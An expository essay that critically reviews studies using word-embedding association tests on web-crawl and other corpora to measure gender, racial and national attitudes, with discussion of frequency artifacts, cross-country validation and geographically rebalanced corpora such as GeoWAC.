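Bailey and colleagues chose Common Crawl, despite its lack of documentation, because it was the largest corpus available and they wanted to study "culture broadly rather than in a specific domain". They describe the result as a bias in "our species' collective view of itself". That is a big claim to base on English text from a crawl with very few pages under African domain endings.

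Elsewhere they are more careful. They ask whether the result arises because men may write more of the web. They consider this somewhat unlikely because men are also overrepresented among biomedical authors, yet the biomedical vectors showed about the same bias. They also leave open whether a feature of English causes the bias, and suggest training vectors on text from particular groups, such as British and American writers.

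### Race, gender and class together

WEAT compares groups along one dimension at a time. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) combined two, gender and race, in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*. For each of 100 personality traits, they calculated whether it was closer to words for men or women, and to words for White or Black people. They used the two results to assign each trait to one of four groups, such as White women. They mainly used GloVe's 840-billion-token vectors, but repeated the analysis on two sets of vectors trained on Wikipedia.

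| Group | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% |

White men have the most traits in all three sets, so that finding doesn't depend on the crawl. But the share of traits closer to words for Black people does, rising from 11% in the crawl vectors to 33% and 36% in the others. GloVe produced both of the first two columns, so the choice of program can't explain the difference between them, but the amount of text might, because the crawl set had far more.

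Charlesworth and colleagues checked the method against US labour statistics for 143 occupations. White men had the most occupations in both, 59% in the vectors and 48% in the statistics. Individual occupations matched less well. The vectors put 57% of them in the right group for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class.

The paper reports that these rates are no better than chance, but its test statistics correspond to a chance rate of 50%, which is too high for a choice among four groups. Assigning occupations at random in the same proportions would match about 37%, 27% and 37%, so the vectors did better than the paper suggests. When Charlesworth and colleagues kept only occupations with a clear majority, such as those with under 30% or over 70% women, about 70% matched.

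As with the earlier occupation results, a match with US figures doesn't establish where the writers live. The word list for White people includes *American*, on the grounds that people tend to think of Americans as White. A trait can therefore appear to be associated with White people because writers use it about Americans. Replacing the full lists with the four most central words for each group gave similar overall conclusions, which suggests that they don't depend on any single word.

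Charlesworth and colleagues describe their text as "everyday English language" and don't discuss who wrote it. They criticise large language models such as GPT for unrepresentative training data and a lack of transparency, but both criticisms also apply to the GloVe crawl set.

### Errors that look like attitudes

A WEAT score can also reflect things other than how writers describe a group. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that researchers first used WEAT to show that vectors can reproduce human associations, and only later, by a "somewhat muddy logical journey", to predict bias. Predicting bias requires a more accurate measure.

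**Word frequency.** Common words tend to score as male even in text without meaning. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia and trained vectors on the result. No word in such text has a connection with men or women, so every score should be close to zero. Instead, words that occurred more than about 10,000 times had a strong male bias on average, and rare words had a female bias in GloVe. Valentini and colleagues suspect this happens because words for men are more common than words for women. In Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times.

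This is not limited to gender. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that the similarity of randomly chosen words in shuffled text also depends on their frequency.

One reason is that the length of a vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose *door* has a dot product of 6 with both *man* and *woman*, because writers use it the same way with each. If the vector for *door* has length 5, *man* has length 4 and *woman* has length 3, the cosine is 6/20 = 0.30 with *man* and 6/15 = 0.40 with *woman*, so *door* looks female. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that, with one attribute word on each side, WEAT gives such a neutral word a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. The proof assumes that the vectors fit the counts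 perfectly, which real vectors don't.

Frequency could explain part of Bailey and colleagues' first result, since *people* and *someone* are very common words. They found that words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in the crawl, and argued that frequency could explain their findings only if it pushed the scores in one direction. The shuffled text shows that frequency can do this. Their trait results are harder to explain by frequency, at least in GloVe, because most of the traits are fairly rare words, which the error would push towards women, but they came out closer to men. Valentini and colleagues didn't test fastText, so its error could be different.

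They recommend a measure that uses counts instead of vectors:

log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

One measure compares how often *x* appears near the words in A and near those in B. If *brave* makes up 3 of every 10,000 words near words for men and 1 of every 10,000 near words for women, the ratio is 3. In shuffled text, this measure had a slight male bias but no clear dependence on word frequency. But it requires the original text, so it can't be used on GloVe's 2014 vector sets.

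**Rare names.** Word frequency matters even more when names stand for a group. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) calculated anti-Black WEAT scores from tweets in 214 US metropolitan areas. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' implicit bias, but the relationship fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets.

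They explain that positive words are more common than negative ones, and that training tends to place common words near other common words. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words, whatever people write about those who have them. Nigerian names are probably much rarer than American ones in an English crawl, so they could look unpleasant simply because few Nigerians wrote the pages. A researcher might then mistake a lack of text by Nigerians for hostility to them.

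Common names also differ between countries. Caliskan and colleagues represented men with *Greg*, *Jeff* and six similar names, and women with names like *Donna*. In text by Indian writers, these names would mostly refer to foreigners, so the career test would measure how Indians describe Western men and women. Using local names would solve this problem but make results from different countries harder to compare.

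The result can depend on the choice of words. With only one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosine. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to produce opposite results from the same vectors. *Door* was more male than *curtain* when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both results had the maximum effect size and a p-value of zero.

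Longer word lists give more stable results. Rozado removed random words from the lists that define his scales between social groups and repeated the analysis 500 times. Removing a quarter of the words made almost no difference, and removing three quarters weakened many results but rarely reversed them. He also replaced his list of positive and negative words with 16 others, and the results had an average correlation of 0.84.

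Long lists don't help if the words share a second meaning. *Poor* also means "bad", as in *poor quality*, so it will be close to negative words even if writers have nothing against people without money. *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, which tests vectors from Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter, acknowledges this problem with *rich* and *poor*. Charlesworth and colleagues found the largest differences in positivity between rich and poor. They used several words for each class to reduce the effect of second meanings, but still included *poor*.

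Neutral words can reveal some of these errors. If a list of furniture words gets the same score as a list of African-American names, something other than race probably explains the score. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises many studies for using short word lists and no neutral controls.

Word vectors often have a common direction, which makes unrelated words look similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, almost entirely because both have 10 as their first coordinate. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

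Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this with whitening, which subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after the correction. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it, so the uncorrected scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

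Race results changed most and made up 8 of the 12 results that lost significance. In GloVe, the effect size for the longest lists of European-American and African-American names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The effect size for careers and family fell only from 1.72 to 1.63.

Ono and colleagues don't know why the race results shrank most. Word frequency may be one reason. The directions in which vectors vary most partly reflect frequency, and whitening shrinks those directions. If African-American names score as unpleasant partly because they are rare, whitening would remove some of that effect.

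It is hard to say which scores are right because there is no true value to check them against. Whitening raised the correlation between GloVe's similarities and human ratings of word pairs from 0.48 to 0.59 on one benchmark, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.66 for word2vec, the program behind the Google News vectors. The corrected scores therefore seem more trustworthy for GloVe. However, the GloVe vectors in this study were trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text, so the race result in the 840-billion-token crawl set could shrink by a different amount.

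### The dispute over "culture broadly"

Researchers who treat crawl-trained vectors as a record of a shared culture argue that a corpus written by millions of people averages out individual quirks, and that different corpora give similar results. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of this kind in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* and concluded that vectors give valid and reliable estimates of bias.

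The argument from size is the weaker one, because more text from the same mix of writers only gives a more precise estimate for that mix. Suppose Americans wrote 90% of a corpus's mentions of a group and Indians wrote the rest, and that 40% of the American mentions and 20% of the Indian mentions are negative. The pooled rate is 38%. A random sample of 1,000 mentions would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points, and a billion mentions would estimate it almost perfectly, but it would still be far from the Indian rate.

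Agreement between corpora is better evidence, because the peculiarities of any one source can't explain it. Caliskan and colleagues repeated their tests on vectors trained on Google News and again found large, significant effects. The gender scores of occupations in the two sets correlated at 0.88. Results from Rozado's seven sets, trained on sources including Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and Common Crawl, had an average correlation of 0.77.

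The sets agree more about some groups than others. In all seven, Rozado found that positive words were closer to words for liberals than to words for conservatives. Words for good looks and wealth were also consistently closer to positive words, and in most sets African-American names were closer to negative ones. But general terms for ethnic groups had associations in opposite directions in some sets and no clear association in others. The direction also varied for sexual orientation. In most sets, words for women were closer to positive words than words for men were, but the Twitter vectors showed no overall difference. A researcher who used only one set could have reported any of these results as an attitude of English speakers.

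Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, list some earlier studies that found the choice of corpus changes the measured beliefs and others that found little effect. Both findings can be right, since results for occupations and gender are similar in almost every corpus, while results for words for ethnic groups are not.

The corpora are also not fully independent, because a web crawl includes Wikipedia and news sites. All of these sources may have too many American writers, in which case they would give similar results even if people in Nigeria or India held different views. Errors in the measure can also produce similar results across corpora. For example, *poor* also means "bad" in news, encyclopedia articles and tweets, and African-American names may be rare in all three.

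If the writers shared a culture, their locations would matter less. Joseph and Morgan explain that much of social psychology assumes that people in a culture agree on most beliefs about social groups, so a fairly small sample can represent everyone. They apply this assumption to American culture and mention that it has exceptions. Extending it to everyone who writes English online requires much more agreement, which is impossible for some associations. Caliskan and colleagues cite tests in which Korean and Japanese participants each associated the other group with less pleasant words. A pooled set of vectors has only one score for *Korean* against *Japanese*, so it can't match both groups' associations.

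## Checking the associations against people in known places

To find out whose attitudes a set of vectors contains, researchers need vectors from several places and a measure of the people there that doesn't depend on text, such as a survey, an attitude test or an official statistic. If vectors contain the attitudes of the people who wrote the text, then places where people connect men with careers more strongly, for example, should also have vectors in which words for men are closer to words for careers.

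Vectors from different regions differ, as their low neighbour overlap showed, but attitudes may not be the reason. Even a correlation with a survey has more than one possible explanation. People in a country with many women in government will write about women and politics together whether or not they approve. The amount of text from a place and the frequency of a name in that text can also affect the vectors, and either may happen to vary with people's attitudes.

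### English tweets from 99 countries

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, used tweets from 2018 to train separate vectors for 99 countries and for 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They presented the study at a workshop in Florence in August 2019 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026).

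They used only English tweets and sorted them by the location attached to each one. The number of tweets ranged from 98,000 for Mauritius to 122 million for the UK, so they sampled 10 million wherever they had more than that.

For each place, they built a scale from male to female and measured where a list of words on one theme fell on it:

bias(W) = mean of w · (f − m) / |f − m| over all words *w* in W

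Here f is the average vector of words for women, m is the average vector of words for men, and W is the themed list. A higher value means the theme is closer to words for women. The researchers then compared these values with 18 international and 5 US statistics on gaps between men and women. The table gives some of the strongest results.

| Places | Theme | Closer to words for women where | Variation explained |
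|---|---|---|---|
| 99 countries | Government | Women had more political power | 28% |
| 99 countries | Workplace | More professional and technical workers were women | 27% |
| 99 countries | Illness | Women's healthy life expectancy was lower relative to men's | 31% |
| 51 US regions | Threat | Women earned less relative to men | 51% |
| 51 US regions | Crime | Fewer state legislators were women | 42% |

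Four lists of random words never explained more than 9% of the variation in any statistic, so the themed results are unlikely to be pure chance. But these are the best of 162 international and 45 US pairings, and some of their strength comes from how Friedman and colleagues chose the words. For each pairing, they picked the words from the themed list that worked best in a fifth of the places, then tested them on all the places, including that fifth. When they picked the words using every US region, the variation explained for threat and pay rose from 51% to 61%. With GloVe instead of word2vec, it was 30%.

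The pay result also doesn't hold for countries, since none of the themed lists was strongly related to the international measure of wage equality.

The weakest step is restricting the tweets to English. In Canada, English tweets come from a broad part of the population. In Brazil or Egypt, they probably come mostly from visitors and from educated people with contacts abroad, but the statistics describe everyone in the country. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a follow-up, *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* (2020), which covers 143 countries.

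The statistics also measure women's circumstances, which people write about. If a country has a woman as finance minister, *minister* will often appear near *she*, even in tweets by people who want her to resign. The follow-up measures attitudes more directly by using the World Values Survey, which asked people in 55 of the countries about men and women. People were more likely to agree that men are better suited to business and politics in countries where words for childcare, community and illness were closer to words for women. This is better evidence that the vectors contain attitudes, although the survey answers and the English tweets came mostly from different people.

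### Attitude tests in 25 languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, avoided the English-only problem by using vectors in each country's main language. To measure how strongly people associate men with careers and women with family, they used Implicit Association Test results from 657,335 people in 39 countries, who had taken the test on a public website between 2005 and 2016.

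They had native speakers translate the test's words, except for Filipino, where they used dictionaries. They then calculated a WEAT-style score for each language using two sets of fastText vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and one on film and television subtitles. For each language, they averaged the human scores over the countries where it is the most spoken language.

When a language's word vectors showed a stronger association, its speakers tended to have a stronger implicit association too. The correlation was 0.48 across 25 languages for vectors trained on Wikipedia, and 0.50 across 20 languages for vectors trained on subtitles. These figures are imprecise because there are so few languages, and the margin of error for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74. Some Wikipedia articles are translations, so Lewis and Lupyan also trained vectors only on articles originally written in each language.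 The correlation rose to 0.60, as we would expect if translated text dilutes local associations.

The vectors didn't reliably predict how strongly people said, when asked directly, that they associate men and women with career and family. The correlation was 0.34 for Wikipedia and −0.08 for subtitles, and neither was statistically significant. People's implicit and explicit scores were also barely correlated across countries, so whether the vectors match people's attitudes depends on which measure one accepts.

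The weakest step is the link between the people tested and the language. Lewis and Lupyan didn't know what language anyone spoke at home and assumed it was the country's main one. They point out that this is doubtful for India, where Hindi is one of many languages. Everyone also took the test in English. Lewis and Lupyan argue, reasonably, that this makes a difference between languages harder to find, but it also means the Japanese and Turkish participants were people who visit English-language psychology websites.

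Age and grammar could also explain the correlation. The median age of a country's population predicted implicit scores better than the vectors did (a correlation of 0.61), but the vectors still predicted the scores after Lewis and Lupyan controlled for median age and national income. Grammar matters because some languages require separate words for a male and a female nurse. Even a Spanish leaflet encouraging men to become nurses has to use these forms, so they can affect vectors without reflecting anyone's opinion. Speakers of languages with more such job titles had stronger implicit associations (a correlation of 0.57). When analyzed together, the job titles and the vectors each predicted the scores independently, so grammar doesn't explain the whole result.

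A second part of the study compares Britain and the United States, which removes the problems of translation and grammar. This part is also the most relevant to English web crawls. Lewis and Lupyan trained vectors on equal amounts of British and American text and used 31 attitude tests on pairs such as *rich* and *poor* or *tradition* and *progress*. They registered their prediction before seeing most of the data. When an association was stronger in one country's vectors, it tended to be stronger among that country's participants too.

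The correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.3, so the vectors accounted for about 9% of the variation. With only 31 associations, its margin of error just includes zero, although the effect was significant in the paper's model of the individual test results. There were only 1,522 British tests, or about 49 per association, compared with 25,523 American ones. The British text also dates mostly from before the mid-1990s, while the American collection continues well beyond then, so some of the differences between the vectors may be due to the dates of the texts.

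### Stereotypes and national wealth

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed...*, used ready-made fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia for 82 languages and on Common Crawl for 75. In each language, she measured how strongly the vectors associated men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. She translated the word lists with Google Translate and repeated the analysis with translations from ChatGPT.

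Income and individualism are properties of countries, while the vectors belong to languages, so Napp had to match the two. She did it in these steps:

1. For each language, look up which countries contribute to its edition of Wikipedia, and how much.
2. Choose the country that contributes the most.
3. Give the language that country's national income and its score on a widely used index of individualism.
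4. Use the same country for the language's Common Crawl vectors.

The last step assumes that people who write web pages in a language live in the same places as its Wikipedia editors. The Wikipedia figures are also estimates. Zachte, who wrote Wikimedia's reports on edits by country, explains that each edit is located by looking up its internet address.

Stereotypes were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries, according to both sources:

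| Correlation of overall stereotype score with | Wikipedia vectors | Common Crawl vectors |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Individualism | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The English vectors, which stand for the United States, had a career score of 0.042 in the crawl. The Bengali vectors, which stand for Bangladesh, scored −0.003, meaning almost no association. When Napp entered income and individualism together, only individualism remained significant.

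Wikipedia and the crawl both show this pattern, but their scores for individual languages match less closely. The overall scores correlated at 0.59, with 0.66 for careers, 0.49 for mathematics and 0.42 for science. A language that looks strongly stereotyped in Wikipedia can therefore look average in the crawl.

Even this agreement is partly due to overlapping training text. Napp's crawl vectors are the 157-language fastText set, which Grave and colleagues trained on Wikipedia as well as Common Crawl. In languages with little web text, Wikipedia could make up a substantial part of the training data. A comparison without this overlap would need vectors trained on Common Crawl alone.

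The amount of text could also explain the pattern. Vectors trained on little text are noisy, and noise tends to shrink the difference between two groups of words. Poorer countries' languages usually have less web text, so they could look less stereotyped for that reason. Napp mentions that the volume of text depends on internet use and economic development. The pattern also held when she kept only the largest contributors to Wikipedia, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

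Some of the words also suit rich Western countries better. The science list includes *NASA* and *Einstein*, and the arts list includes *Shakespeare*. A weak association with *NASA* in Bengali may mean that few Bengali writers discuss the agency, not that they see science as equally suited to men and women. The result for careers and family is more reliable because those words are more ordinary.

The weakest step for this question is Napp's choice of outcomes. She compared the vectors with income and individualism, neither of which measures what people think about gender. Her result would be interesting if we already knew that the vectors measure each country's stereotypes, but it can't establish that they do. Lewis and Lupyan's correlation with attitude tests supports that assumption for 25 languages, most of them large.

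### When a language stands for a country

Matching languages to countries works tolerably for Estonian because nearly all its speakers live in Estonia, so most Estonian text comes from people there. But more than a quarter of Estonia's residents have Russian as their first language, and their attitudes will mostly be missing from Estonian vectors.

English and Spanish are much worse. In *How many people edit in your favorite language?*, published in Wikipedia's newspaper *The Signpost*, Smallbones (2019) used Wikimedia Foundation data to count editors who made at least 100 edits in September 2019.

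| English Wikipedia | Share of very active editors | Spanish Wikipedia | Share of very active editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.9% | Spain | 35.9% |
| United Kingdom | 16.7% | Argentina | 17.2% |
| Canada | 6.2% | Mexico | 12.1% |
| Australia | 5.3% | Chile | 8.7% |
| India | 4.4% | Colombia | 7.0% |

The counts are approximate because the foundation publishes only ranges, and it omits some countries, including Venezuela. Even so, choosing the country with the most editors would make Spain represent Spanish, though nearly two thirds of these editors are elsewhere and Mexico has the most native speakers.

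Napp checked her results in two other ways. In one, she gave each language a weighted average of the countries that contribute to it. In the other, she dropped every language in which no single country contributes more than half. The results held both times. On Smallbones's figures, the second check would remove both English and Spanish, so the overall pattern probably doesn't depend on them. The pattern therefore provides little information about English.

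Arabic poses a further problem because people in different Arab countries write in it to different extents. Tony1 (2013), in *Who reads which Wikipedia?*, found "astonishing variety" in how much Arab countries used the Arabic, English and French editions. The data are old and count page views rather than edits. But if educated Moroccans often write in French and educated Saudis in Arabic, Arabic vectors will underrepresent Moroccans, and French vectors will mix some of them with writers in Paris, Montreal and Dakar.

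A different error arises when a researcher gives every country the score of its main language. Suppose the researcher has vectors for Spanish, Estonian, Finnish and Japanese, and assigns the Spanish score to 17 countries. The spreadsheet now has 20 rows:

| Language | Stereotype score (invented) | Rows in the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.01 | 17 |
| Estonian | 0.03 | 1 |
| Finnish | 0.04 | 1 |
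| Japanese | 0.05 | 1 |

With 20 independent observations, a correlation of 0.44 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the researcher has made only four measurements of language, which raises the threshold to 0.95. A single bad translation in the Spanish word list would change 17 rows, and statistical software would count them as 17 separate pieces of evidence.

Lewis and Lupyan's main analysis avoids this by counting each language once, but one of their additional results does not. They report a correlation of 0.64 between national income and the Wikipedia scores across 37 countries, which have at most 25 different language scores among them. Their confidence interval is 0.40 to 0.80. Treating only the 25 languages as independent widens it to about 0.33 to 0.83. This still excludes zero, but the interval for a weaker correlation might not.

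Countries with different languages aren't fully independent data points either. Sweden and Norway have similar languages, incomes and histories, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated countries would. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few control for such links. In its simulations, most of the common controls still left too many false positives. Napp did control for continent and language family, which is better than no control but may not be enough.

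### How rare names can look like prejudice

Van Loon and colleagues found a misleading correlation, even though their design seemed the best of the four. They worked within one country and one language, knew roughly where each tweet came from, and had separate measures of the attitudes of people in the same places.

The researchers located tweets by map coordinates or by the place in the user's profile. They removed retweets, since those contain other people's words, and left out areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets. This left 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Most of these areas had too few tweets to train good vectors alone, so the researchers first trained a shared set on a million tweets sampled from all the areas. They then continued the training separately for each area with 500,000 local tweets and ran WEAT on the resulting vectors. They did this five times and averaged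 the scores.

The table shows how areas' anti-Black WEAT scores relate to five measures of racial attitudes or segregation. The usual controls are poverty, population, density, education, rural households and census division. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Measure | No controls | Frequency of Black names | Black share of population | Usual controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.06 | 0.12* | 0.22* |
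| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.10 | 0.16* | 0.14* |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.10* |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18* |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12* |

In the first column, areas with more anti-Black vectors had more implicit bias but less racial resentment. This is hard to explain if the vectors measure prejudice, but easier if they measure how few Black people live in an area. The implicit and explicit bias averages include test-takers of every race, and Black Americans on average show less bias against Black people, so areas with few Black residents will tend to have higher averages. The resentment and affirmative action figures come only from white respondents, so they don't have this effect.

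Name frequency can produce such a correlation even if nobody in any area writes a hostile tweet:

1. Fewer Black residents in an area means fewer tweets that mention names such as *Jamal* or *Latisha*.
2. Every area supplies the same number of tweets, so these names are rarer in that area's training text.
3. Training groups these names with other rare words, which are more often negative.
4. WEAT gives the area a higher anti-Black score.
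5. The area's average implicit bias is also higher, because of who lives there and takes the test.

Four invented areas show what happens next:

| Area | Black names as a share of all the names counted | WEAT score | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 5% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Across all four areas, WEAT scores and implicit bias correlate at 0.95. But A and B have the same name frequency and identical implicit bias, even though their WEAT scores differ. The same is true of C and D. Among areas with equal name frequency, the WEAT score provides no information about implicit bias.

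In the real data, controlling for the Black share of the population didn't fully remove the effect of name frequency on the vectors, because that share explains just over half of the variation in name frequency. The usual social and economic controls explained even less of the variation in implicit bias.

The study doesn't prove that the vectors contain no racial attitudes. With 214 areas, it could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.1. Prejudice might also make people mention Black names less often, in which case controlling for name frequency would remove some of the real effect. Still, without this control, researchers have no good reason to attribute such a correlation to attitudes.

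The same problem could affect the gender studies, since Valentini and colleagues found that gender scores depend on word frequency. If people in some countries write *she* more often relative to *he*, vectors trained on their text could have different gender scores for that reason alone. Napp's checks cover different word lists, translations, measures of wealth and types of grammar, but neither Napp nor Lewis and Lupyan describe a check for word frequency.

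### Ratings of emotion in three languages

*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, May 2026) compares emotional meaning in Polish, English and French. It starts with words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how much it excites or agitates) and, except in French, dominance (how much in control it makes people feel).

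For each language and rating, they found the direction in the vector space along which the ratings rise fastest. With Polish vectors, the ratings predicted in this way correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.81 for valence, 0.66 for arousal and 0.75 for dominance. The English vectors, which were the GloVe set trained on Dolma, reached 0.77, 0.58 and 0.67. (The paper's French correlations are identical to its English ones to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

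To compare languages, they used vectors that other researchers had rotated so that translations lie close together. They then calculated the cosine between the two languages' directions. A cosine of 1 would mean that the rating works the same way in both languages.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | No French ratings |
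| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | No French ratings |

English and Polish speakers largely agree on which words are pleasant but agree less on which words suggest control. Sikora and colleagues looked for the words that accounted for each difference. They found that arousal was more closely tied to killing and illness in Polish, and to sightseeing and colourful decoration in English. They treat these contrasts as hypotheses for later studies.

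Their caution is justified, because some of the differences clearly come from the training text. The groups of words that separated the languages included Polish towns, American counties and Quebec surnames such as *Tremblay* and *Gagnon*, which show that French vectors don't represent France alone. One English group contains *unblock*, *indeffed* and *muzemike*. The first two look like terms Wikipedia's administrators use when they suspend an account, and the third appears to be a username. A researcher who didn't recognise the source might mistake this group's associations for English speakers' feelings about being blocked.

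The study is good evidence that word vectors reflect how speakers of a language rate words emotionally. It is weaker evidence about differences between speakers of different languages, because the three lists of rated words also differ in content and length, with 13,915 words in the English list and 1,031 in the French. Using the same concepts in every language would remove that problem.

### What a convincing study needs

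No study so far combines a known author location, matched topics, a control for frequency and a suitable outcome measured without text.

| Comparison | How it locates writers | Topics matched? | Frequency control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from 99 countries | Location attached to each tweet, English only | No | None described | Gender-gap statistics |
| 25 languages | Main language of the country | No | None described | Attitude tests |
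| Britain and the US | National text collections | Partly | None described | Attitude tests |
| Wikipedia and crawl vectors | Country with the most Wikipedia contributions | No | None described | Income and individualism |
| 214 US areas | Coordinates or user profile | No | Yes | Attitude tests, surveys and segregation |

To work out which country a web page comes from, the researcher could start with country-code domains and site owners' descriptions of themselves, then check a sample from each country by hand. Errors matter most when they are concentrated in one country, for example if most of the "Nigerian" pages came from foreign news agencies.

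Besides matching the types of site, a researcher who studies women and politics should repeat the analysis without sentences that name politicians. If the association between women and government disappears, it came from reports about a few ministers.

The simplest way to control for frequency is to choose the text so that each group's names or words occur equally often in every country's sample. If that would discard too much text, van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring the frequencies and including them in the analysis. A list of neutral words provides a further check.

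The outcome measure should come from a survey that asks a representative sample about the same association, in the language they normally use and in about the same years as the text. Official statistics are less suitable because people write about the facts behind them. Volunteers on a psychology website are better, but they may differ from the rest of their country as much as its web authors do.

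The number of places is harder to fix. A study needs about 85 independent places for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and there aren't 85 countries with plenty of English text. A study can avoid this problem by using many associations in two places, as Lewis and Lupyan's British and American comparison does.

A researcher could extend that design to Nigeria and India, and test whether each country's vectors fit its own people best. Suppose that, over 100 associations, Nigerians' survey answers correlate at 0.5 with Nigerian vectors and at 0.3 with American vectors. The Nigerian text then contains information about Nigerian attitudes that the American text lacks. If both correlations are 0.5, the survey gives no reason to prefer the Nigerian vectors, even if many words have very different neighbours in the two sets.

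## Rebalancing a corpus by country and documenting what stays unknown

Researchers who know roughly which country each page comes from can change the mix of text before they train word vectors. If American pages outnumber Nigerian ones by a hundred to one, researchers can discard some American text, give Nigerian text more weight, or train a separate set of vectors for each country. For the first two options, they have to decide what the right mix is.

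### How GeoWAC resamples the crawl

Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, present GeoWAC, a family of 50 corpora in 48 languages. An earlier paper, *Mapping Languages and Demographics*, had examined whether corpora could represent populations in proportion to their size, and GeoWAC is an attempt to build such corpora. Its text comes from Dunn's Corpus of Global Language Use, which assigns Common Crawl pages to countries by the ending of their domain names.

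For each language, every country gets a target share of the words:

target share = (population × share of people online × language's share of the country's web text) / (sum of the same product over all countries)

Dunn and Adams balance each language's corpus by where its internet users live, so if Ireland has 5% of the world's English-speaking internet users, 5% of the English corpus should be Irish. Many countries have no census of language use, so they estimated each language's share within a country from the web corpus. Their internet figures come from a 2011 UN publication, while the web text dates from 2014 to 2019. The targets are therefore too low for countries such as India, where most people came online later.

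A program then trims the corpus to the desired size:

1. Calculate each country's current share of the words.
2. Subtract its target share.
3. Remove 1,000 words from the country with the largest difference, unless it is already down to a million words.
4. Repeat until the corpus is small enough.

The paper's printed loop runs while the corpus is *smaller* than the desired size, which is presumably a misprint. As written, it would never start on a corpus that is too large and never finish on one that is too small.

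Here is the corrected procedure on an invented corpus of 100 million words, with a desired size of 50 million:

| Country | People | Online | Text in the language | Target share | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 50% | 60% | 60% | 30 million | 30 million |
| B | 20 million | 90% | 100% | 36% | 60 million | 18 million |
| C | 4 million | 50% | 100% | 4% | 10 million | 2 million |

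At the start, B is 24 percentage points above its target, C is 6 above and A is 30 below. The program removes text from B until B has about 33.5 million words. By then C's share has risen because the corpus has shrunk, and B and C are each 9.6 points above their targets. The program then trims B and C together, and all three countries reach their targets when the total reaches 50 million words.

This works only because A had enough text. If A had started with 10 million words instead of 30 million, the program would stop with 10 million from A, 30 million from B and 10 million from C, so A would make up 20% of the corpus instead of 60%. Meeting the targets would require cutting the corpus to fewer than 17 million words.

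Dunn and Adams aimed for one billion words for most languages and two billion for the most widespread. They divided English into three corpora because people in France, Russia and many other countries publish so much English that a single corpus would have left little room for countries where English is the main language. They did not balance the corpora for the 24 languages with fewer than a billion words, including Hindi, and only listed how much text each country supplied.

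### Do the shares match the populations?

Dunn and Adams say the corpora match the real geographic distribution of each language. The table compares their inner-circle English corpus with the six countries' 2017 populations. Internet access is high in all six, so including it would change the middle column only a little.

| Country | Share of the six countries' people | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
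| United States | 70% | 24.48% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 22.74% |
| Canada | 8% | 24.98% |
| Australia | 5% | 0.53% |
| Ireland | 1% | 24.98% |
| New Zealand | 1% | 2.29% |

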